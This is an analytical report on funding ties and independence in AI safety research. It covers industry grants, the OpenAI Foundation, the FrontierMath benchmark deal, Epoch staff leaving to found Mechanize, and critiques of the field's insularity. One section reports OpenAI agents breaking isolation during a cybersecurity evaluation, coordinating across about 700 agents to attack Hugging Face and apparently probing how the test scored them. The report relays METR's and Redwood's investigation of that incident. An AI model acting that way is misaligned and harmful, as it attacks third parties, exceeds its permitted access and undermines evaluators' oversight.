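The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business, as well as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The institute, a government body, runs the project and so acts as an intermediary between the companies and the researchers, but it also tests leading companies' models. Manifund found no published figures for how much each backer gave, so outsiders can't tell what share of the money came from the companies.

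The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian said it would shut down, and the Forum took over running the fund itself. The change may not matter much, because the fund has named no new grantees since December 2025 and seems to be winding down.

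Nvidia has promised $250 million in computing for British research, or $50 million a year, which is more than most of the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. The comparison overstates Nvidia's spending, because computing probably costs a chipmaker less to provide than researchers would have to pay for it. The gift could also encourage researchers to choose projects that need a lot of Nvidia's hardware.

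The terms of a gift can protect a company's business without affecting anyone's results. For example, small startups can apply to Mercor's safety fund only if they don't compete with Mercor by selling AI training data. Few safety researchers will mind this condition, but one that excluded research on the donor's own models would be much more serious.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that is supposed to keep OpenAI to its mission. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put its value at roughly $130 billion, mostly on paper, because much of it is a 26 percent stake in the company. A 1 percent fall in OpenAI's value would therefore cost the foundation about

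$130 billion × 0.01 = $1.3 billion,

which is ten times the $130 million in AI resilience grants that it said in June 2026 it was finalising. If a grantee discovered a serious safety problem at OpenAI, publishing the discovery could cost the foundation far more than it had spent on the research.

The foundation and the company also share leaders. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board, which worries watchdog groups. In March 2026, OpenAI began looking for an executive director for the foundation, and it had not named one by mid-year. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the AI resilience team. Directors who sit on both boards know more about the company than outsiders would, but they are partly judging themselves when they decide whether the company has kept to its mission.

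By 1 November the foundation had still not published a list of its AI resilience grants. This may be because the work is new, since only three members of the team are publicly named and other funders also publish grants late. But without the list, conflicts of interest are harder to spot. The team's subjects include the safety of AI models, so a group that evaluates OpenAI's models could be receiving the foundation's money, and its readers wouldn't know unless the group disclosed it.

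The foundation has been more open about some of its other giving, including a $40.5 million round of grants to nonprofits working on civic engagement and workforce development. That was about 0.03 percent of the foundation's paper value. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called it "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

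Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished maths problems, in November 2024. The best-known models solved less than 2 percent of them. In December OpenAI presented its new o3 model, which scored just over 25 percent. The public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that one of Epoch's contractors then complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about the funding.

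Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore test its own models on most of the benchmark as often as it liked.

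Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but it acknowledged that it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, later admitted that it had told only those who asked. Some of the others might have refused to write problems that could help a company improve its models, and Epoch took that choice away from them whether or not OpenAI misused their work.

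Critics also questioned whether OpenAI's access to the problems inflated o3's score. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Critics pointed out that a verbal promise is hard to enforce and that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, for example by testing many versions of a model and developing the ones that score best. OpenAI staff replied that they had downloaded the problems long after fixing o3's training data and hadn't used them to guide its development. The critics showed that OpenAI could have inflated the score, but they had no evidence that it did.

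The holdout set can help to settle such disputes, because a model that had benefited from seeing the solutions should do worse on problems whose solutions its developer never saw. Epoch was still finalising the set when it published the terms. With only 50 problems, the test can also miss a fairly large effect. Suppose a model scores 25 percent on the problems OpenAI could see. If the holdout problems are equally difficult and the model had no unfair advantage, it should solve about

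50 × 0.25 = 12.5

of them. But luck alone would reduce its result to eight or fewer about 9 percent of the time. A fall from 25 percent to 16 percent would look suspicious without proving anything.

FrontierMath also contained errors that could have affected any company's score. Epoch addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems in a corrected version released in June 2026.

In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath had reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. He promised that Epoch would tell all contributors who was paying, disclose funders before releasing a benchmark, keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access. These are good rules, but they came too late for Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section. OpenAI had already commissioned it and would be the only company with access to it.

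Epoch still does paid work for AI companies, including Google, and uses the profits to support its public research. Sevilla says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. Epoch publishes a list of its partners, but some of its reports for them are private. In 2025 it was considering testing models before release, but worried that confidentiality agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned.

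### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025, three months after his apology, Besiroglu announced that he was leaving to start Mechanize with the Epoch researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. The startup makes simulated workplaces and other training material for AI agents, and its stated aim is to "enable the full automation of the economy". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been helping companies build more powerful AI.

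Some critics thought the founders had used money from donors worried about AI to gain knowledge and reputations that they were now using to speed up AI development. Others were more concerned about trust, since researchers may share less with a forecasting group whose staff might leave and use what they learned to build a company.

Barnett replied that Mechanize had its own funding, had taken no philanthropic money meant for other work, and didn't plan to make meaningful use of the benchmarks, data or tools from his previous jobs. He also thought it absurd that working for a grant-funded organisation should oblige someone to follow its donors' views permanently. His critics produced no evidence that anyone had misused money or data. It is harder to rule out that the founders used what they had learned about AI trends at Epoch, because people keep that kind of knowledge when they change jobs.

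Sevilla responded to the criticism in June 2025, writing that his staff disagreed about whether faster AI progress would benefit society and that Epoch AI was "decidedly neutral" on the question. He said Epoch wasn't meant to produce new companies, but that it was natural for people to leave and start them. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start the safety group Apollo Research. Sevilla added that Epoch might negotiate a fair price with employees who wanted to make money from work they had done there.

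This makes Epoch's position clear to anyone who donates now. Whether earlier donors have a fair complaint depends on what Epoch told them when it asked for money. Coefficient, at least, agreed to a $68 million renewal more than a year after Mechanize started.

*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. In September, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Google had completed a deal to hire people from the startup. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to his LinkedIn profile. The price under discussion was about 22 times Epoch's three-year grant. A forecasting nonprofit will find it hard to keep people who can earn that much by building the technology they study.

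None of this shows that the founders' plans influenced the research they did at Epoch. A fair check would compare the papers they wrote in their last year there with other groups' work on the same questions. Epoch publishes much of its data, which would make the comparison easier.

Epoch could try to prevent similar departures by hiring only people who worry about AI risk, but this might bias its forecasts. It could instead ask new employees to agree to a waiting period before joining or starting an AI company, though this would deter some good applicants and could be hard to enforce.

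### Three rules on company money

METR, the Astralis Foundation and Coefficient have each adopted a rule to protect their independence.

| Organisation | Rule | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No payment from AI companies for evaluating their models | Free access to models and computing credits |
| Astralis Foundation | No money from major AI companies or their employees | Money from outside investors in those companies |
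| Coefficient Giving | Shares from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies go to the Against Malaria Foundation by default | Exceptions, and shares that its donors own personally |

METR's rule stops a company from rewarding a favourable evaluation with a larger fee. But the company still decides which unreleased models METR can test, for how long and with how much information. METR depends on this access, so it has a reason to avoid annoying the companies that provide it.

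Astralis also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy, and says none of its donors dominates its pooled fund. Under the policy as Manifund describes it, Astralis would refuse $1,000 from a junior Anthropic employee but accept a large gift from an early investor who had never worked there. The policy could also cost Astralis donations, because funders expect much of the new money to come from Anthropic and OpenAI staff.

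Coefficient explained its rule on 22 October 2026. It expects to invest in several AI and biosecurity companies over the coming years and wants to fund AI policy without a financial interest in the companies the policy would affect. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's page on the arrangement, the planned investments come to hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, but nobody knows yet what the shares will be worth.

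Giving the shares away greatly weakens Coefficient's financial interest but may not remove it, because Coefficient has supported the malaria charity for years. Suppose Coefficient donates shares worth $100 million and their value doubles. The charity has an extra $100 million, so Coefficient could reduce its next cash grant and spend the money elsewhere. Coefficient's staff may also want a company to succeed because they chose it. Coefficient could make the rule more convincing by publishing any exceptions and the reasons for them.

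### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to analyse what had happened, which put the two nonprofits in a difficult position. Both published reports in August. Redwood could survive without OpenAI's approval because it had a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and METR had a rule against accepting payment from companies.

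METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. These figures were embarrassing for OpenAI because they showed that its isolation had failed on a large scale. An investigator trying to please the company would have been tempted to omit them, so their publication is good evidence that METR could report unwelcome facts.

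METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. This is an interpretation, and outsiders would need the agents' messages and reasoning to check it. Two groups studying the same incident can catch each other's mistakes, but OpenAI presumably controlled the records both used. If it had withheld something important, both could have missed it.

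Coefficient had long funded Redwood and would look good if people respected Redwood's report, but its good relations with Anthropic could have created a bias against OpenAI. Nothing in METR's main findings suggests that such a bias affected the investigation, and exaggerating would have damaged Redwood's reputation with AI companies.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the incident secret. An accident that stayed inside a company would be a harder test of independence, because METR and Redwood would learn about it only if the company chose to tell them.

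### Influence in Washington and OpenAI's subpoenas

In his 2023 Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics he quoted feared that this would draw attention away from AI's present harms, and thought that strict licensing rules could help the leading companies by keeping smaller competitors out. Horizon and Open Philanthropy disputed that the fellowships served such an agenda.

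The payments are well documented, but their effect on policy is much less clear. An office that already worries about catastrophic risk may be more likely to want a Horizon fellow, so its later proposals could seem to reflect the fellow's influence even if the fellow had none. A better test would compare these offices with similar ones that asked for a fellow and didn't get one.

OpenAI has used the courts to ask who funds its critics. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in connection with Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was backing the groups. Two of them, Encode and The Midas Project, said he had not funded them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said OpenAI had also asked for private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded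 that it was reasonable to ask about Encode's funding because the group had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case.

The purpose of a subpoena is to find out whether a tie exists, so it isn't evidence of one. Encode's brief was a fair reason to ask about money from Musk, but a weaker reason to ask about the group's work on state legislation. Answering a subpoena can be expensive for a small nonprofit, even one with nothing to hide. Funders and grantees may also write less down if they expect their messages to end up in court, leaving future researchers with fewer records of how they made their decisions.

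## Interviews, fieldwork and critiques of the research community

Interviews and fieldwork can show how people came to worry about AI and why they study one question rather than another. Grant lists and headcounts leave this out. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University made the broadest claim from this kind of evidence in "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power", a 2024 special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Critics inside and outside the field also say that the community depends on too few funders, listens too little to outsiders and neglects the harm AI does today.

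### The interview studies

In three other studies, researchers questioned people directly. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) compared how effective altruists came to fund work on tropical diseases, meat grown from cells and AI safety. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project published by FAR.AI, McLean (2024) asked safety researchers what they expected to happen and what mistakes the field had made. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and AI ethics about research with human subjects.

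| Study | When | People | Who is missing or over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taillandier and colleagues | 2016 to 2021, with later additions | 46 interviews, plus 15 on AI safety | Mostly people around San Francisco, Oxford, Cambridge and London |
| McLean | March 2023 to February 2024 | 17 interviews | Nobody from MIRI, and nobody who dismissed existential risk from AI |
| Bo and colleagues | 2026 | 93 survey answers and 17 interviews | 71 percent academics, 91 percent in North America or Europe |

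These samples weren't random, so eight out of 17 interviewees doesn't mean 47 percent of the field. McLean looked for people with varied opinions, senior people, and people he could easily reach. He warns that interviewees who didn't mention a criticism may still have agreed with it.

Several people involved in these studies also have a stake in the dispute. According to Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), the special issue's editors argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. McLean interviewed Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, who also commented on a draft. Bo and colleagues disclose that they have expertise in the methods they want others to use.

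### One community or several

Ahmed and colleagues studied how people build and maintain this community, with its shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, then analysed four "sites": web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They aimed to describe the community in detail rather than measure it, and chose not to study AI ethics or other communities in depth. CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, also advertised a talk by Ahmed on a second project, about how alignment specialists do their work.

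The lack of a comparison with other fields is a serious limitation. Economists also advise students, make forecasts, write papers and award prizes, so these activities alone can't show that AI safety researchers are unusually united. AI safety funding is more unusual, because one organisation, Open Philanthropy, paid for forecasting groups, safety research and a prize competition. Its judgement could therefore affect at least three of the four sites.

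McLean's interviews suggest that people in the field share a concern about existential risk from AI more than a set of beliefs about it. Seven of his 17 interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be an improved version of models like GPT-4, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two rejected it. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported a pause. McLean sought out varied opinions, which probably exaggerated these disagreements. But everyone he interviewed took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so his results can't show how many people in the field doubt the risk.

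The interviewees also criticized their own field. Nine complained that it relied too much on long, abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, defended MIRI's theoretical work, arguing that researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Five interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing, although all three were founded partly out of concern about safety. Daniel Filan compared this to finding that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. These opinions date from the time of GPT-4, and some interviewees may have changed their minds since.

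### Influence or connection at the four sites

Ahmed and colleagues describe the four sites as mechanisms for developing and spreading ideas. Finding the same people and ideas at several sites shows that the sites are connected, but showing influence requires evidence that someone believed or did something they otherwise wouldn't have.

Forums and career advice can reach people before they choose a job. The study opens with an invented computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate how to do the most good. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. Ahmed and colleagues say, plausibly, that this approximates real careers. But a student who already feared AI might have sought out the group, and could have taken the same job without it.

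A computer science graduate student quoted by Taillandier and colleagues provides better evidence that an idea can change what someone works on. As he remembered it, he at first disagreed with the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the part of philosophy that deals with how much the welfare of possible future people matters.

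OpenAI's product releases also appear to have influenced what people discuss on LessWrong. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of the forum's discussions about AI risk, used a text classifier to measure how often people wrote about different kinds of risk. The discussion moved towards more tangible risks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a little further after GPT-4. Most people wrote about the full range of risks instead of dividing into camps, which supports the idea of a single community.

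The career advice may favour research over founding organisations. *AI safety undervalues founders* criticises 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, for featuring researchers more than founders, and says that the founders on its podcast nearly always have research-heavy roles. This would steer listeners towards research if they imitate the guests, but the essay does not describe what the audience did afterwards.

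Forecasts turn a general worry into a date or probability that a funder can plan around. The best evidence that forecasts influence funders is Open Philanthropy's call for better benchmarks, which it launched partly because of a forecasting tournament. Published forecasts probably mattered less when Open Philanthropy first chose AI as a cause. As Taillandier and colleagues point out, people at Open Philanthropy noted in 2015 that neither expert surveys nor extrapolations from current progress were reliable guides to future breakthroughs. Karnofsky relied on his own estimate of the odds instead.

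Research papers can turn a moral concern into a technical problem that people without the concern are happy to study. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others with setting the field's early technical agenda. The paper was about unintended and harmful behaviour in badly designed AI systems, which can interest a programmer who has no view about future generations. Citing such a paper is therefore weak evidence that someone shares the community's values or has joined it. Companies also had their own reasons to study these problems. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a forum post about the community's record, thought any organisation trying to make a reliable AI product would do work like Redwood's anyway.

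Prize competitions pay people to think about a question the funder has chosen. Schukraft (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy's contest on AI timelines and catastrophic risk attracted 135 entries. The funder wanted arguments that might change its own views. An entry could do this by moving a judge's central estimate, changing the shape of the judge's probability distribution, clarifying a concept or identifying a crux.

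In the comments on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind. An outsider would need to know this, because the 135 entries show only that the contest attracted attention. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters thought human extinction from AI was very unlikely. A funder that wanted only to spread its own views would have had little reason to reward that report.

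### Dependence on a few funders

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe methodology. They said at the time that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that there had been arguments about whether to publish it and whether potential funders in effective altruism would refuse to support them and their institutions. They thought academics should never have to worry that disagreeing with funders will hurt their careers.

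Their account is good evidence that people feared losing funding, but not that any funder punished them. The fear can do harm by itself, because it can stop someone from writing a critical paper, and a grant list would not show that. The fear is also understandable, since one funder provides more than half of the field's main private funding and several others share evaluators.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, told McLean that the field tends to favour people worried about AI risk when it gives out jobs and grants. A funder trying to reduce a risk will naturally prefer applicants who believe in it, but this can exclude the people most likely to find out that the funder is wrong.

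Taillandier and colleagues trace the dependence to how the cause began. Effective altruists working on tropical diseases could pay for more of what already seemed to work, such as bed nets and deworming pills, but in AI safety they mainly set out to create the academic expertise. A funder in that position pays to train the experts who will later advise it on grants.

The same study argues that effective altruists judged the cause mainly by intuition about its very high expected value. One interviewee, who gave mostly to a malaria charity, said such expected values were "kind of like magic numbers". Karnofsky's case for AI did depend on personal judgement, but he expressed it as a probability and published his reasons, so others could dispute it. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told the interviewers that the leaders of effective altruism had moved towards existential risk more than the rest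 of the community. If so, the leaders' choices probably affected where the money went more than any vote of the members would have.

One reply to the criticism is that hardly anyone else was funding the field in 2016, so most projects could not realistically have found another grant. Ordinary research funding also influenced what people studied. A computer science professor told the interviewers that if he worked on AI safety, which he called a fringe topic, he would lose his funding and couldn't support as many students. This reply explains well how the dependence started, but it does little to protect a critic who needs a grant today. The shortage of other funders has also eased, since more than a dozen private funders now give to the field.

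Berger defends Coefficient by arguing that its early bets on AI, such as the grant that helped start MATS, proved right. But fast progress in AI and a grantee's growth can't show that the grants made anyone safer or that critics got a fair hearing. The sceptical commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* couldn't name a particular alignment breakthrough by MIRI in 25 years or Redwood in five. MIRI itself says its efforts failed. Redwood has a better answer to this criticism because OpenAI asked for its help after the Hugging Face attack, although that shows demand for its expertise rather than a solution to alignment.

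### Insularity and weak peer review

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from some of academia's burdens but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. It notes that neuroscientists, psychologists and theoreticians introduced the first artificial neural networks, so AI drew on several disciplines from the start.

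Eight of McLean's interviewees also called the field too insular. Some wanted more contact with universities or AI ethics researchers, and others complained about jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Gillian Hadfield, who studies how societies create and enforce rules, gave an example of what the field might be missing. Many technical researchers assume there is a set of "human values" everyone can agree on, while social scientists are more likely to think that norms come from people's behaviour towards one another and change with it. If the social scientists are right, training a system to follow a fixed list of values would be a mistake, and the system would need to learn to recognise the rules people actually follow. Hadfield was running experiments on this.

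Holly Elmore of PauseAI US suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that people in the field wanted to work only with people who thought like them. She based this on conversations with some of them, so it may not apply to the whole field.

Much of the research appears only on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. An author can publish a paper there the day it is finished, without adapting it to a journal's conventions, and anyone can reply. Readers' responses sometimes make the research more accurate. A critic's post led the Forecasting Research Institute to correct its account of its expert panel, and readers with inside knowledge improved McAleese's count of the field's staff. Journal review would probably have taken months, and the economists who wrote about AI and extinction had trouble getting any review at all.

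With open comments, nobody has to read a post carefully, a problem that journals partly avoid. A popular argument may attract dozens of corrections while a difficult proof gets none. The commenters may also share the author's assumptions. *Epistemics Part 1*, a critique of effective altruism, accepts that anyone can post on the movement's main forum but argues that the community doesn't treat every voice equally. It also questions how much trust to put in young authors with few scholarly publications. Four of McLean's interviewees similarly worried that too many people adopt the views of a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. If those leaders share a mistake, even hundreds of comments from people who agree with them may not reveal it.

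Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure one part of the problem. He checked ten alignment papers for evidence that anyone independent had tested the main claim, such as a replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break the system. None of the ten cited any. With no positive cases, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval he used is

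z² ÷ (n + z²) = 1.96² ÷ (10 + 1.96²) ≈ 28 percent,

where n is the number of papers and z is the standard value for 95 percent confidence. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research.

This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin. The calculation treats the ten papers as a random sample, and Navaie coded them alone while proposing his own rules to fix the problem. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, because other people usually repeat an experiment only after reading about it. He coded no ordinary machine learning papers for comparison, so safety research may be no worse than the rest of the field. He acknowledges that nine of the ten papers seriously discussed their limitations or remaining risks. He plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

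Readers of the Transformer essay disagreed about how isolated the field is. One agreed with the criticism and added that researchers who speak mostly to one another never learn to explain their work to the public. Another objected that most MATS fellows publish at the main conferences. If so, many newer researchers face outside reviewers, although passing peer review is different from working with people in other disciplines. The co-authorship figures suggest that safety researchers still write mostly with each other, as do ethics researchers.

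### Why few safety researchers study people

Many harms that AI safety researchers worry about, such as manipulation and emotional dependence, happen to people who use AI. Yet researchers often study these harms with automated tests or language models that simulate human reactions. Bo and colleagues asked why so few researchers collect data directly from people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. Of their 93 survey participants, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI's interaction with society, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on ethical questions.

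Participants in all four groups valued research with human subjects, but technical researchers tended to value it less and worked less often with other disciplines. The main obstacles were shortages of time, money and people to study. Some participants also reported pressure from supervisors or institutions, or didn't trust the methods. Participants saw qualitative research, such as long interviews, as especially useful for explaining how harm happens, and thought the field used it too little.

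Technical researchers made some of the same complaints about their own methods. Several interviewees said common tests lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what they are supposed to. One described an "obsession with a single metric", in which people invent a scale from 0 to 100 without showing what the numbers mean.

Researchers in explainable AI developed tools to explain a model's decisions, assuming that people would then make better use of its advice. When others tested that assumption with real users, they found that explanations could make people trust the model too much and make worse decisions. Bo and colleagues fear that safety researchers will likewise spend heavily on technical fixes before finding out how the harm occurs.

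The researchers recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI and did not pay participants. People who already liked research with human subjects were probably more willing to answer, so the survey may exaggerate agreement about its value. The researchers admit that this problem is greater in the interviews, where ten of the 17 interviewees had done such research or something close to it. The reported shortage of money is still useful information for funders, who could pay for participants and interviewers, but that wouldn't help researchers who mainly object to the methods.

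### Present harms and the boundary of the field

Critics often complain that AI safety researchers worry about hypothetical disasters while AI is already hurting people. Lazar and Nelson made a version of this argument in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. They wrote that leading companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought that a purely technical agenda was inadequate and that researchers also had to study the institutions and people around an AI system.

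The complaint that safety research takes money from work on present harms is strongest where the two compete for the same budget, as they can inside a company. It is less convincing about philanthropy. If Coefficient had never funded AI safety, its donors might well have given the money to malaria prevention or pandemic preparedness instead of research on biased algorithms. A critic would need to show where the money would otherwise have gone.

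Some safety researchers accept part of the criticism. Two of McLean's interviewees thought their colleagues had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, on the grounds that extinction was infinitely more important. Gleave pointed out that both groups want independent audits and more testing, and that stopping a language model from producing toxic text is good practice for aligning it in other ways. This is a good case for cooperating on methods, but such cooperation won't help people harmed by technologies that safety researchers rarely study, such as facial recognition.

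Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field's boundaries are narrower than its stated aim justifies. They distinguish a group's "manifest" concept, which its members believe they are using, from its "operative" concept, which determines how they apply a word. Many definitions of AI safety are broad. Georgetown's CSET, for example, defines it as research into the causes of unintended behaviour in machine learning systems and ways to make them work reliably. But in practice, people often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to the field.

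The two philosophers want people to judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, without what they consider arbitrary distinctions. But the size of a possible harm is one of those merits, so funders could accept the broad definition and still specialise. One could choose a project on AI takeover over one on hiring bias because so many more lives might be at stake. Another could choose the project on hiring bias because the harm is certain and the remedy is easier to test.

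Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. If officials invite only specialists in catastrophic risk to a meeting on "AI safety", they may hear nothing about a welfare system that wrongly denies people benefits, even though its victims would reasonably call that a safety problem.
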